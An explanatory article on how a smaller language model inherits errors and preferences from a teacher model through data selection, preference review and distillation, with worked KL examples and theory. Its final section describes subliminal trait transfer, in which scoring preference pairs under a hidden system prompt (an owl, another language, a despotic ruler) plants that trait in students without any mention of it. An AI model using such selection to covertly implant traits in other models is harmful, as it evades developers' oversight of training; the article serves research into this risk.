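# Teacher-model bias: what a smaller language model inherits when a stronger one selects, reviews or distils its training examples

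## How a stronger model takes part in training a smaller one

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To produce text, it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, a process called sampling. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, making some continuations more likely and others less likely.

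Large models are expensive to run, so developers often want a small one that does a single job nearly as well. They commonly use a stronger model, the teacher, to help train the small one, the student. The practice grew out of knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's probabilities in addition to, or instead of, the correct labels. The student may pick up the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skills. Teacher bias is a systematic error or preference of the teacher that the developer did not intend the student to learn.

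### Three jobs for a teacher

Suppose a retailer wants a small model to answer customers' messages. The retailer has 100,000 old exchanges of uneven quality between customers and staff, and access to a strong general-purpose model.

The strong model can select the data by scoring every exchange, and the retailer keeps the 5,000 with the highest scores. The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the token the employee wrote at each position in a kept answer. The loss at each position is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave that token, so the tokens with the lowest probabilities change the student most. The teacher's scores only determine which exchanges are kept, and the student isn't trained on any of the teacher's own writing. The teacher's preferences can still affect the student, because if it gives high scores to long, apologetic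 answers, the 5,000 kept answers will be longer and more apologetic than the original 100,000.

In a closely related role, the teacher writes the answers itself and the student trains on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The student inherits far more from the teacher this way, because it learns to copy the teacher's own wording. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists writing answers as one of a supervisor's basic roles, along with judging responses and predicting a distribution over tokens.

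The retailer does not have to adjust all the student's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026), a student with half a billion parameters had about 8 million trainable ones, roughly 1.7%. However, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) found that LoRA at rank 32 trailed full training by 13% on a mathematics test after SFT. An experiment that finds little inheritance under LoRA may therefore understate how much the student would inherit under full training.

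The strong model can also review answers. The student writes two replies to "My kettle arrived broken", and the teacher marks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs. Write π for the student in training, π₀ for a frozen copy from before this stage, x for the customer's message, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the chosen and rejected replies. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

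where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the student back. The loss falls as the student comes to favour the chosen reply over the rejected one by more than the frozen copy did. Here the teacher passes on a ranking of two items, one bit per pair however long the replies are. It gives no reasons. If the winning reply was correct, polite and twice as long, nothing in that pair reveals which quality won, and a taste for length only shows up as a pattern over thousands of pairs. Many developers ask the teacher for a score in place of a ranking and use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

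Finally, the strong model can grade every token the student writes, a method called on-policy distillation (OPD). The student samples a reply, and the teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token given everything before it. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rated more likely than the student did, and lowers the probability of the rest. A 200-token reply produces 200 scores, while a review of the whole reply produces one. The teacher can also provide its probabilities for tokens the student did not choose, which shows which alternatives it rated more likely and by how much. The cyberattack classifier mentioned above learned from a teacher of this kind. On an ambiguous session, the teacher gave 0.65 for "attack" and 0.35 for "normal", where a plain label would have recorded only "attack".

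This kind of grade measures how expected a token is, not whether it is right. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem itself, penalized the tokens where the reasoning started to go wrong. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

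Training is on-policy when the student learns from text it has just sampled itself, and off-policy when the text comes from another source, such as the retailer's staff or the teacher. A known weakness of off-policy training is that when the student makes a mistake early in a reply, it has to continue from text unlike any it trained on, and it tends to go further wrong. On-policy training covers those situations, but the teacher then has to grade text it would never have written, and Song and Zheng collect evidence that its guidance becomes less reliable on such text.

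### Forward and reverse KL

To pull a student toward a teacher, a developer needs a measure of the gap between them. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which comes in two directions. With p(a) for the teacher's probability of token a and q(a) for the student's:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

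Forward KL averages over the teacher's output distribution, while reverse KL averages over the student's. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical.

In a simple example, only two tokens are possible at some point in a reply, "refund" and "voucher". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The student's forward KL is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01), or 0.144. Its reverse KL is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10), or 0.071.

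| Student's "refund" / "voucher" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.511 |

Forward KL therefore penalizes the student more than reverse KL does for choosing "voucher" less often than the teacher, and less for choosing it more often. As the student's probability of "voucher" approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit while reverse KL levels off at 0.105. The choice of direction matters if offering vouchers is a bad habit of the teacher's, and it also affects how fast the probability of a rare choice changes during training.

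In practice, the developer often rewards only the token the student wrote, using log p − log q. When the 0.50/0.50 student writes "voucher", the reward is ln(0.10/0.50) = −1.61, and when it writes "refund", the reward is +0.59. The average reward is −0.51, the negative of the reverse KL.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show that the choice between student-written and teacher-written text is separate from the choice between forward and reverse KL, giving four combinations. SFT on answers sampled from a teacher is a rough version of forward KL on the teacher's text. In the paper's mathematics experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, reverse KL gave average accuracy 2.45 points higher than forward KL but made the student's output less varied. Developers use both directions in on-policy training, where the student writes the text. *Solar Open 2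 Technical Report* (2026) describes reverse KL, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes forward KL computed on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all the others grouped together.

### Who uses these methods in 2026

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes all three jobs. For the flagship models, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was used to filter out training questions that were hard to verify or too easy, and later to score answers against reference solutions. Six smaller models were instead trained first on answers generated by larger ones. They then generated their own answers and were trained to match the token probabilities that one of two larger Qwen3 models assigned to that text.

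The teacher is often related to the student and no larger. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi trained specialist models in areas such as coding, search and mathematics, then used on-policy distillation (OPD) to merge their skills into one model. The student scored 94.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics test, compared with 93.9 for its best teacher, but 45.4 on BrowseComp, a web-search test, compared with 51.7 for its best teacher. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, uses OPD as the last stage of training, with the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had weakened. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), OPD entirely replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning, and the model in training also judged its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify.

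Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), released in October, is closer to the retailer's case. It is small enough to run on a home computer, and it learned from the much larger Muse Spark both during and after pre-training. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, lists several public toolkits that now support OPD, so smaller developers can use the method too. Training on teacher-written answers is older and probably more widespread. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes step-by-step solutions from frontier models as routine training data for smaller open models. These sources don't show what percentage of all models is trained in these ways, and they don't cover developers who keep their recipes secret.

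### Error, preference and mismatch

A student can come out of training worse than its developer hoped for three quite different reasons.

The teacher may state that the retailer's return window is 30 days when it is 14, or write order numbers in a format the retailer's software cannot read. These errors are the easiest to study because anyone can check an answer against a fact or a specification.

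The teacher may favor long answers, a certain tone, bulleted lists or one side of a political question, though there may be nothing false in any single reply. *GLM-5* reports that optimizing only on model-generated responses drifts toward verbose, formulaic writing, and describes adding answers by human experts to counter this. Meta's team removed every Muse Spark transcript that revealed which model had written it, so that the student would not pick up the teacher's identity. A small model that copied the habit of introducing itself as Muse Spark would be making a false statement.

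A teacher may also be a poor match for its student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student with two teachers of broadly similar ability. The teacher whose likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start produced the clearly better student. In another test, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with slightly higher scores. The student fell back to about where it had been before the reinforcement learning. A much weaker teacher, the student's own earlier version, brought it down to the same level. *MOPD* (2026) reports a more severe failure. When the developers switched to a stronger mathematics teacher from outside the student's own lineage, training grew unstable,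 and one variant collapsed around step 18.

Mismatch matters here mainly because it can be mistaken for inheritance. In these cases the student got worse even though the teacher scored well on the same tasks, so a drop in the student's score is weak evidence that it inherited an error. To show inheritance, an experimenter has to measure the particular error or preference and find more of it in the student.

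### Bias relative to what?

Developers often want the smaller model to copy its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a company's internal documents, and its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then ran on-policy distillation (OPD) with the original model as the teacher. The score recovered to 83%, and the share of questions about the company that the model answered correctly rose from 36% to 41%. The developers wanted to restore the original model's conversational manner, including its usual answer length, so it would make no sense to call that length a bias.

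The training objective cannot make this distinction either. Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the student matches the teacher in everything, good and bad. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is desirable by the teacher's standards. But the retailer cares about its own standards, and the formula has no term for them.

Bias has to be measured against a stated target. A teacher that offers vouchers in 10% of complaints has a bias of 8 percentage points if company policy is 2%, but no bias if the policy is 10%. In the second case, a student that copies the teacher perfectly has been trained successfully.

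### What a control student adds

The obvious way to measure what the student picked up is to test it before and after training. But if it offered vouchers in response to 4% of complaints before training and 9% after, the teacher may not be responsible for all of the 5-point increase.

Training also changes a model in ways unrelated to the teacher's quirks. When Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using text it had generated itself, the model's instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate, even though teacher and student were identical at the start. The likely cause is that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, and the differences add up.

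A control student separates the effect of the teacher's bias from the effect of training itself. It starts from the same weights and trains on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but its teacher lacks the bias. If the biased teacher's student rises from 4% to 9% and the control rises from 4% to 7%, training itself accounts for 3 of the 5 points and transmission for 2. If the control instead dropped to 1% while the biased teacher's student stayed at 4%, transmission would be 3 points, but a before-and-after test would miss it.

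The cleanest control teacher is a copy of the biased teacher without the planted habit. An unrelated model that doesn't favour vouchers will differ from the biased teacher in many other ways, and experiments by Li and colleagues show that changing the teacher can have a large effect even when the scores are close. For data selection, examples chosen by the unbiased copy make a better comparison than examples picked at random. A student trained on 5,000 random exchanges differs from the retailer's student in the quality of its data as well as in the teacher's preferences. Each arm also needs several runs, since sampling alone makes identical set-ups produce different results.

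A retailer that rents a commercial model has no unbiased copy to compare it with. Researchers solve this by adding a bias to a model themselves, so that they can compare the versions with and without it. However, the biases they add may be cruder than those of real teacher models.

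## What theory predicts about inherited error

Theorists can make the unbiased comparison directly, because their mathematical models define both the truth and how the teacher departs from it. They can also study questions that no experiment can settle, such as what a student would inherit with unlimited data. However, most of the results concern regression, linear models or a choice between two tokens, and *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) reports that few analytic studies consider a teacher that itself deviates from the truth.

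How much of the teacher's error the student inherits depends largely on whether the teacher errs in the same direction every time or at random, and on whether the student gets any information besides the teacher's output.

### Copying a biased teacher

In the simplest case, direct imitation, the teacher labels a set of inputs and the student trains to reproduce the labels. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, call this soft matching and ask what happens when the teacher has a fixed bias. Their teacher is a procedure for fitting a function to data. They focus on kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve but penalizes large coefficients. The penalty pulls every estimate toward zero, so a teacher with penalty λ recovers only a fraction σ/(σ+λ) of a pattern that has strength σ in the data.

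Suppose the retailer wants a small model to predict the refund a customer is due. With σ = 4 and λ = 1, the teacher recovers 80% of the pattern, so it predicts £8 when the correct refund is £10. A student that matches the teacher perfectly also predicts £8. Training the student on more of the teacher's labels would only bring its prediction closer to £8.

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a general version of this. As long as λ stays fixed, the student's worst-case squared error stays above a positive constant at every sample size. The developer can freely tune the student's own penalty, γ, but no value prevents this, because γ only adds shrinkage in the same direction. Fixing λ is a strong assumption, since a statistician would normally reduce λ as the data grew, and the teacher's bias would then fade.

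### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright's alternative, residual-as-teacher, keeps the same biased teacher but gives it a different job. It needs some inputs with correct answers (the source data) and a set of unlabelled inputs of the kind the student will face in use (the target data). The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The student makes a prediction for every source input, and the developer subtracts the correct answer to get the residual.
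2. The developer fits the teacher to these residuals, so that the teacher predicts how wrong the student is on a given input.
3. The teacher estimates the student's error on each target input.
4. The student subtracts some fraction of the estimated error from its target predictions, then refits itself to the corrected values.

The loop ends when the student stops changing. In the refund example, a student that starts at £0 has a residual of −£10. The teacher shrinks this by 20% and reports −£8, so the student moves to £8. The next residual is −£2, the teacher reports −£1.60, and the student moves to £9.60. One more round brings it to £9.92. These figures assume full-sized steps, no noise and no penalty on the student. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias now shrinks the corrections, and a student that is already right needs none. The method still depends on the teacher detecting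 the error. If the teacher misses a pattern completely, it reports a residual of zero and the student never learns that pattern.

In the kernel setting, the resulting student's error falls at the best possible rate, so no method using the same data can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. If the strength of the kth pattern falls as k^(−2α) in the source data and k^(−2β) in the target data, the squared error with n labelled examples falls as n^(−2β/(2α+1)). For α = β = 1 this is n^(−2/3), so 1,000 times as much data cuts the squared error by a factor of 100, while the soft-matching student's error levels off.

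The theorem allows source and target inputs to come from different distributions (covariate shift), but it requires the relation between inputs and correct answers to be the same in both. It also assumes that the student's model class contains the true function. Yamamoto and Wainwright leave open whether the method stays optimal outside this setting. They tested it on photographs from ten classes, with a small neural network as the teacher and artificially corrupted images as the target. Soft matching had a slightly lower loss when the corruption was mild. Residual-as-teacher had the lower loss as the corruption grew, though for one of the two corruption types this happened mostly when the teacher was severely biased. A method whose error stays constant in the limit can therefore still have the smaller error on an easy problem.

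For language models, the main obstacle is that the teacher has to learn from the student's residuals in every round. A retailer that rents a commercial model by the token usually can't refit the model this way and may lack correct answers for the inputs that matter. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) addresses the lack of feedback with a method for language models that corrects teacher bias without rewards from the target domain. Its convergence bound combines the student's progress under gradient descent, the calibration error and the error from using finitely many samples. Part of the proof relies on drawing student parameters uniformly at random, which would be an impractical way to search the weights of a real language model.

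### Why a rare error passes slowly under reverse KL

The kernel results describe what a student eventually converges to. On-policy distillation (OPD) usually stops well before convergence, so the speed of inheritance also matters. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate this speed for a choice between two tokens, one of which is an error.

Let p be the student's probability of the error and q the teacher's. The student computes a score, or logit, for each token, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the error, ln(p/(1−p)), written logit p. For two tokens, the reverse KL is

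$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Its slope with respect to p is logit p − logit q. However, training changes the scores and only affects p through them. Raising the error's score by a small amount raises p by p(1−p) times that amount, so the slope with respect to the score is p(1−p)(logit p − logit q). Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the error's score against this slope and moves the other token's score equally far the opposite way, which doubles the effect on the log-odds:

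$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \Delta\,\text{logit}\,p = 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,p)$$

For forward KL, the slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1−p)). Multiplying by p(1−p) cancels the denominator:

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \Delta\,\text{logit}\,p = 2\eta\,(q - p)$$

The factor p(1−p) remains only under reverse KL, and it is tiny when the student rarely makes the error. Suppose the teacher wrongly offers a voucher in 20% of replies (q) and the student in 0.07% (p). Then logit q is −1.39 and logit p is −7.26, a gap of 5.88. Reverse KL moves the student's log-odds by 2 × 0.0007 × 5.88, or about 0.008η. Forward KL moves them by 2 × 0.1993, or about 0.4η, which is 48 times as far.

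| Student's error rate (teacher's: 20%) | Reverse KL, in units of η | Forward KL, in units of η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.399 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 3% | 0.122 | 0.340 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.600 |

When the teacher grades only the tokens the student wrote, a student that offers a voucher in 7 replies out of 10,000 almost never gets rewarded for one, although the reward is large when it comes. Using the teacher's probabilities for every possible token gives exactly the average of these sampled updates, so the student's low voucher rate still limits how fast it learns to offer them. Forward KL avoids the problem by training on the teacher's choice at each point, whatever the student would have written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's answers does the same, so it should also pass on rare errors quickly.

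The last two rows of the table show that under both objectives the student's error rate settles at the teacher's, falling to it if the student errs more often than the teacher. Reverse KL therefore gives no permanent protection against the teacher's errors. It is commonly said to be "mode-seeking", letting a student ignore some of what the teacher does, but that matters when the student is too limited to match the teacher, and here the student can match it exactly.

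The speed gap also narrows during training, because the factor increases with p. Integrating the two formulas shows that the student would take about 11 times as long to go from 0.07% to 10% under reverse KL, far less than the initial ratio of 48 suggests. Nearly all of the extra time passes while the error is still rare, so a developer who checked the student then would rarely see it and might wrongly conclude that it had been blocked.

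The formulas apply to good behaviour too. If the teacher asks for an order number in 20% of replies and the student almost never does, the student will be slow to learn the habit under reverse KL. Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments with planted errors support the predicted difference between forward and reverse KL, though not the exact speeds.

### When a reward competes with the teacher

Pure distillation pulls the student only toward the teacher. Many developers also reward the student for correct answers, which pulls it in a different direction. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to find where the student settles under both influences.

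Let θ* be the weights that minimize the reward loss and θ* + b the weights that minimize the distillation loss, so that b is the teacher's bias. Near these points, treat both losses as quadratic bowls with the same curvature H. If the developer adds the distillation loss with a constant weight w, the gradient of the total is

$$H(\theta-\theta^{*}) + w\,H(\theta-\theta^{*}-b)$$

Setting it to zero gives the weights where the student settles, and putting these back into the reward loss gives the cost:

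$$\theta_w = \theta^{*} + \frac{w}{1+w}\,b \qquad\qquad \text{excess reward loss} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w}{1+w}\right)^{2}\lVert b\rVert_H^{2}$$

With w = 1, the student ends up halfway between the reward's optimum and the teacher's, and incurs a quarter of the loss it would incur by copying the teacher completely. With w = 0.1, it ends up 9% of the way towards the teacher's optimum and incurs less than 1% of that loss. Zhang and colleagues call this a bias floor because longer training doesn't change these figures. The floor disappears only if b is zero or the developer reduces w to zero.

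In the kind of reinforcement learning Zhang and colleagues use, the student writes K answers to each question and learns from the differences in reward between them. If every answer is wrong, there are no differences and the student learns nothing, so a biased teacher is better than no signal. They therefore use the teacher only on questions where all K answers fail. If the student solves a question with probability s, this happens with probability (1−s)^K. For K = 16, that is 18.5% of the time when s = 0.1, 2.8% when s = 0.2 and 0.3% when s = 0.3. The teacher's weight falls toward zero as the student improves, and the floor falls with it. But the teacher keeps its full weight on any question the student never learns to solve.

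They tested this on science questions with an 8-billion-parameter student. The teacher was a running average of the student's own weights that could also see the correct solution. Average accuracy was 56.7% with reward alone, 65.7% with the teacher alone and 70.3% with the rule that withdraws the teacher. These results fit the theoretical model, though the experiment measured accuracy and not inherited errors.

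A teacher that sees the correct solution can still be biased, because it has to grade text that contains the student's mistakes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that when the student's text already contains an error, OPD can bring the student closer to the teacher without improving its accuracy. The same training pipeline did significantly improve a weaker student on an easier benchmark, where more of the student's text was presumably correct.

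The quadratic model also assumes that the reward changes along every direction in which the teacher is biased. Suppose the retailer rewards correct answers and the teacher tends to apologize too much. The apologies don't affect the reward, so the student would keep the habit even if the teacher were withdrawn late in training. The bias floor therefore applies best to errors that affect the reward.

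### Filtering out mismatched data

Theory gives a clear case for using a teacher to select data. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) studies models that learn from pairs of images and captions by giving matching pairs similar internal representations. Many captions scraped from the web are unrelated to their images. If n is the total number of pairs and c is the fraction that match, the student's error without filtering scales as 1/(c√n), with matching upper and lower bounds.

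The filtering procedure trains a teacher on half of this messy data. The teacher scores each pair in the other half by how similar its representations of the two items are, and the student trains on the pairs that score above a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, the student's error is at most of order 1/√(cn), the same rate it would get by training on exactly the pairs that match. If only a tenth of the pairs match, an unfiltered student needs about 100 times as much data as it would if every pair matched, while a filtered one needs about 10 times as much.

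When c is smaller still, below roughly 1/r² where r is the number of underlying concepts, the bound no longer depends on c. The filter then does better than the person with perfect knowledge, because it also keeps some mismatched captions that happen to suit their image. However, n must still be at least of order 1/c², and the theorem shows that a good threshold exists but gives no general way to find it.

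A teacher trained on bad data can clean up bad data in this setting because the mismatches are random. The errors from wrong captions average out, so the teacher still learns the right relation between images and text, though more weakly. A teacher's consistent preference for apologetic replies would not average out. The theorem doesn't cover preferences of this kind, but a log-linear account of selection does. Pareek and colleagues warn that filtering can worsen a dataset's biases by keeping more of some subpopulations than others.

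### Learning from a noisy teacher

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also studies random errors, this time with the student imitating the teacher directly. The goal is for the student to match a clean teacher, but it only has access to a noisy version. At each token, the noisy teacher follows the clean one with probability 1−ε and otherwise draws from some noise distribution.

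SFT on the noisy teacher's answers works badly for long replies. Even if the noise level ε and the noise distribution are known exactly, the number of examples the student needs can grow as (1−ε)^(−H), where H is the number of tokens in a reply. At a noise level of 1%, this is a factor of about 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000. Roughly one 1,000-token reply in 23,000 contains no errors, and once a reply has gone wrong, it no longer shows what the clean teacher would have done at that point.

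The exponential growth disappears if the student writes the text and the noisy teacher supplies its prediction at each step. In general, the number of rounds needed then grows at most with the square of the reply's length. Matching the noisy teacher directly would teach the student the noise, so the same noise is mixed into the student's probabilities before the two are compared. They then agree when the student's original probabilities match the clean teacher's. This correction changes what the student converges to, whereas the choice between forward and reverse KL changes only how fast it converges.

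The noise distribution is unknown in practice, so Sriraman and colleagues also analyse that case, assuming that the clean teacher always has one right token. A student can then recover that token, whatever the length of the reply, as long as the noise never makes a wrong token more likely than the right one. For example, a teacher that is wrong 60% of the time still qualifies if no single wrong token accounts for more than half of the errors, because the right token then has a probability of 40% and any wrong one at most 30%. But if the teacher gives a 30-day return window in 90% of replies and the true window is 14 days, the student will learn 30 days as the right answer.

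Their experiments used only the favourable kind of noise, which choosing the teacher's most likely token removes. In one, the teacher added 31 numbers modulo 7 while the researchers randomly corrupted a fifth of its tokens, and every token after the first error. Students trained with the new method reached perfect accuracy, while those trained with SFT or ordinary OPD learned nothing after more than a million queries. In the other, a 1-billion-parameter teacher solved school mathematics problems at sampling temperature 4, which flattened its probabilities so much that its accuracy fell from about 60% to zero. Only students trained with the reverse-KL version of the new method learned anything. Raising the temperature did not change which token the teacher rated most likely at each step.

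### What the models leave out

None of these models describes a language model learning a teacher's preference by gradient descent. Sriraman and colleagues' guarantees are for algorithms that compare a finite list of candidate students, which a developer cannot do with billions of weights, and their own experiments use gradient descent. The two-token formulas describe gradient descent, but only for an error the student makes in a single step. A preference for long answers depends on hundreds of small decisions, many of which a student may already make fairly often, so a student that never writes long answers won't necessarily be slow to learn to write them.

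The most serious gap in the two-token derivation is that it assumes training can adjust the scores at each decision separately. In a real network, the same weights produce the scores at every point in every reply, so a training step on one message also changes the student's behaviour on others. Under reverse KL, the direct gradient on a rare error is so small that these side effects can easily outweigh it. AdamW, the usual optimizer, also rescales the step for each weight, so a weak gradient doesn't always mean a small change.

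Li, Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,424 fixed pieces of text where the student could make the error, with starting probabilities from about 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 100. If each decision followed its own formula, the log-odds should have moved almost in proportion to the starting probability. Under reverse KL, the size of the change was almost unrelated to the starting probability. They therefore rely on the formula for the direction and end point of the effect, and make no claim about its speed.

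Shared weights can also lead the student to learn an error that the formula gives it almost no push to learn. Suppose the retailer's student often rambles, while the teacher stops sooner but sometimes leaves out the return address. Training then frequently pushes the student to stop earlier. The same weights also affect whether it stops just before the return address, so it may start leaving the address out too, even though it almost never did before.

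## Experiments in which the teacher only selects the data

If the strong model writes no replies for the retailer and only chooses which old exchanges the student trains on, random mistakes in its choices would mostly average out, but a consistent preference would not. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a preference can reach the student. In its experiments, students began to bring up a particular animal, or to answer in another language, after training on existing English text that the teacher had not written and that never mentioned the animal or used the language.

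### Scoring pairs by a hidden preference

The method, Logit-Linear Selection, works on the kind of pairs that DPO uses: a message x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The researcher writes a system prompt s, a standing instruction that a model reads before the conversation, such as "You really love owls." The teacher then computes the probability P of each answer twice, with the system prompt and without it. The pair's score is

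$$w = \big[\log P(y^{+}\mid x,s) - \log P(y^{-}\mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log P(y^{+}\mid x) - \log P(y^{-}\mid x)\big]$$

Each bracket is the teacher's margin in favour of the chosen answer, so the score is the amount by which the system prompt widens that margin. Researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train the student on them with DPO, without the system prompt. In practice, they divide the score by the length of the answers, because long answers would otherwise tend to get the most extreme scores.

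For example, the teacher might assign log-probabilities of −40.0 and −42.0 to the two answers in pair A without the system prompt, and −39.5 and −42.3 with it. The margin grows from 2.0 to 2.8, so the score is 0.8.

| Pair | Margin without the system prompt | Margin with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the researcher keeps A and C and discards B. Yet B is the pair where the teacher most clearly agrees that the chosen answer is better, and in C the teacher prefers the rejected answer both times. The score does not depend on the quality of the answers, and none of the three pairs has to mention an owl.

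### Why weak correlations add up

The explanation starts from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. Imagine a table of log-probabilities with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every combination of message and answer. Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, cite measurements showing that such tables have a simple structure in modern models. About 10,000 numbers for each row and each column are enough to reproduce most of the table:

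$$\log P(y\mid x,s) \approx \varphi(s)\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

Here φ(s) is a vector that represents the system prompt, and ψ(x, y) is one that represents the message and answer. Adding the owl prompt moves the first vector from φ(∅), its value with no system prompt, to φ(s). If v is the difference between them, the score becomes

$$w \approx v\cdot\big[\psi(x,y^{+}) - \psi(x,y^{-})\big]$$

The score therefore measures how far the difference between the two answers points in the owl direction. For two replies about a broken kettle, the score will be tiny but rarely exactly zero.

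Shetty and colleagues then assume that fine-tuning barely changes ψ and mostly moves the student's φ(∅), which determines how it behaves with no system prompt. Training pushes φ(∅) toward the sum of the difference vectors in the data. Suppose every difference vector has length 1, with a component of 0.02 in the owl direction and the rest in a random direction. Over 25,000 pairs, the owl components add up to 500, while the random parts largely cancel and leave a vector about a third as long (√25,000, or about 158). In a random subset, the owl components would have both signs and mostly cancel too.

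This example exaggerates the effect, because real pairs also share directions unrelated to owls, such as a general preference for helpful answers. These also add up, and the student learns them at the same time.

Shetty (2026) states a formal version in a talk titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. If the teacher is nearly the same model as the one the student starts from, then the margin shifts of any student that comes close to minimizing the DPO loss on the selected pairs will correlate with those the system prompt would have caused. The theorem gives the direction of the change, but not how often the student will name owls. For a preference to reach an unrelated student, ψ must also be roughly the same in both models.

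Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on SFT data, because the examples are less varied and mostly reflect what the dataset was meant to teach. In preference data, the differences between chosen and rejected answers vary more, which leaves more to select from.

### What the students picked up

In the experiments Shetty describes, the teacher was OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It scored the examples in Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training assistants, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth after removing examples directly related to the trait.

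In the animal-preference experiments, the researchers removed every pair that mentioned the animal. They then asked the student ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned it. One student, asked about personal budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes". In the language experiments, they kept only English pairs and counted the answers in the target language. A third system prompt, which described a despotic ruler, made students give more harmful answers.

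According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selected subset works on students with different architectures. Subliminal learning through teacher-written number sequences, by contrast, works best when teacher and student share a base model.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the owl experiment on four other datasets, using the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as both teacher and student.

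| Dataset | Pairs scored | Share with a positive score | Pairs used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 1,550,000 | 48% | 37,209 |
| SHP (from Reddit) | 327,976 | 47% | 15,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,878 | 47% | 14,995 |
| OpenAssistant | 32,939 | 42% | 13,978 |

Slightly less than half of the pairs in each dataset scored above zero. This fits the log-linear account, in which nearly every pair leans slightly toward or away from owls. Feng and colleagues trained the students on only the first 20 tokens of each answer. They then had each student write 200 short stories and counted those with an owl. The untrained model included an owl in 0.5% of its stories.

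Students trained on the Stack Exchange and SHP pairs did acquire the preference. People wrote the answers in both datasets, so these are the clearest cases of a teacher passing on a trait through selection alone.

How strongly the students acquired the owl preference depended on the training settings. Feng and colleagues found that raising β in DPO from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference on both datasets, even though a higher β keeps the student closer to the frozen copy and might be expected to protect against unwanted traits. At 0.02, students trained on SHP barely acquired the preference, and at 0.64 some or all of the gain disappeared. When students did acquire it, they acquired it more strongly with LoRA than with full training, although LoRA's weaker results on mathematics would suggest the opposite. A LoRA experiment can therefore overstate this kind of inheritance.

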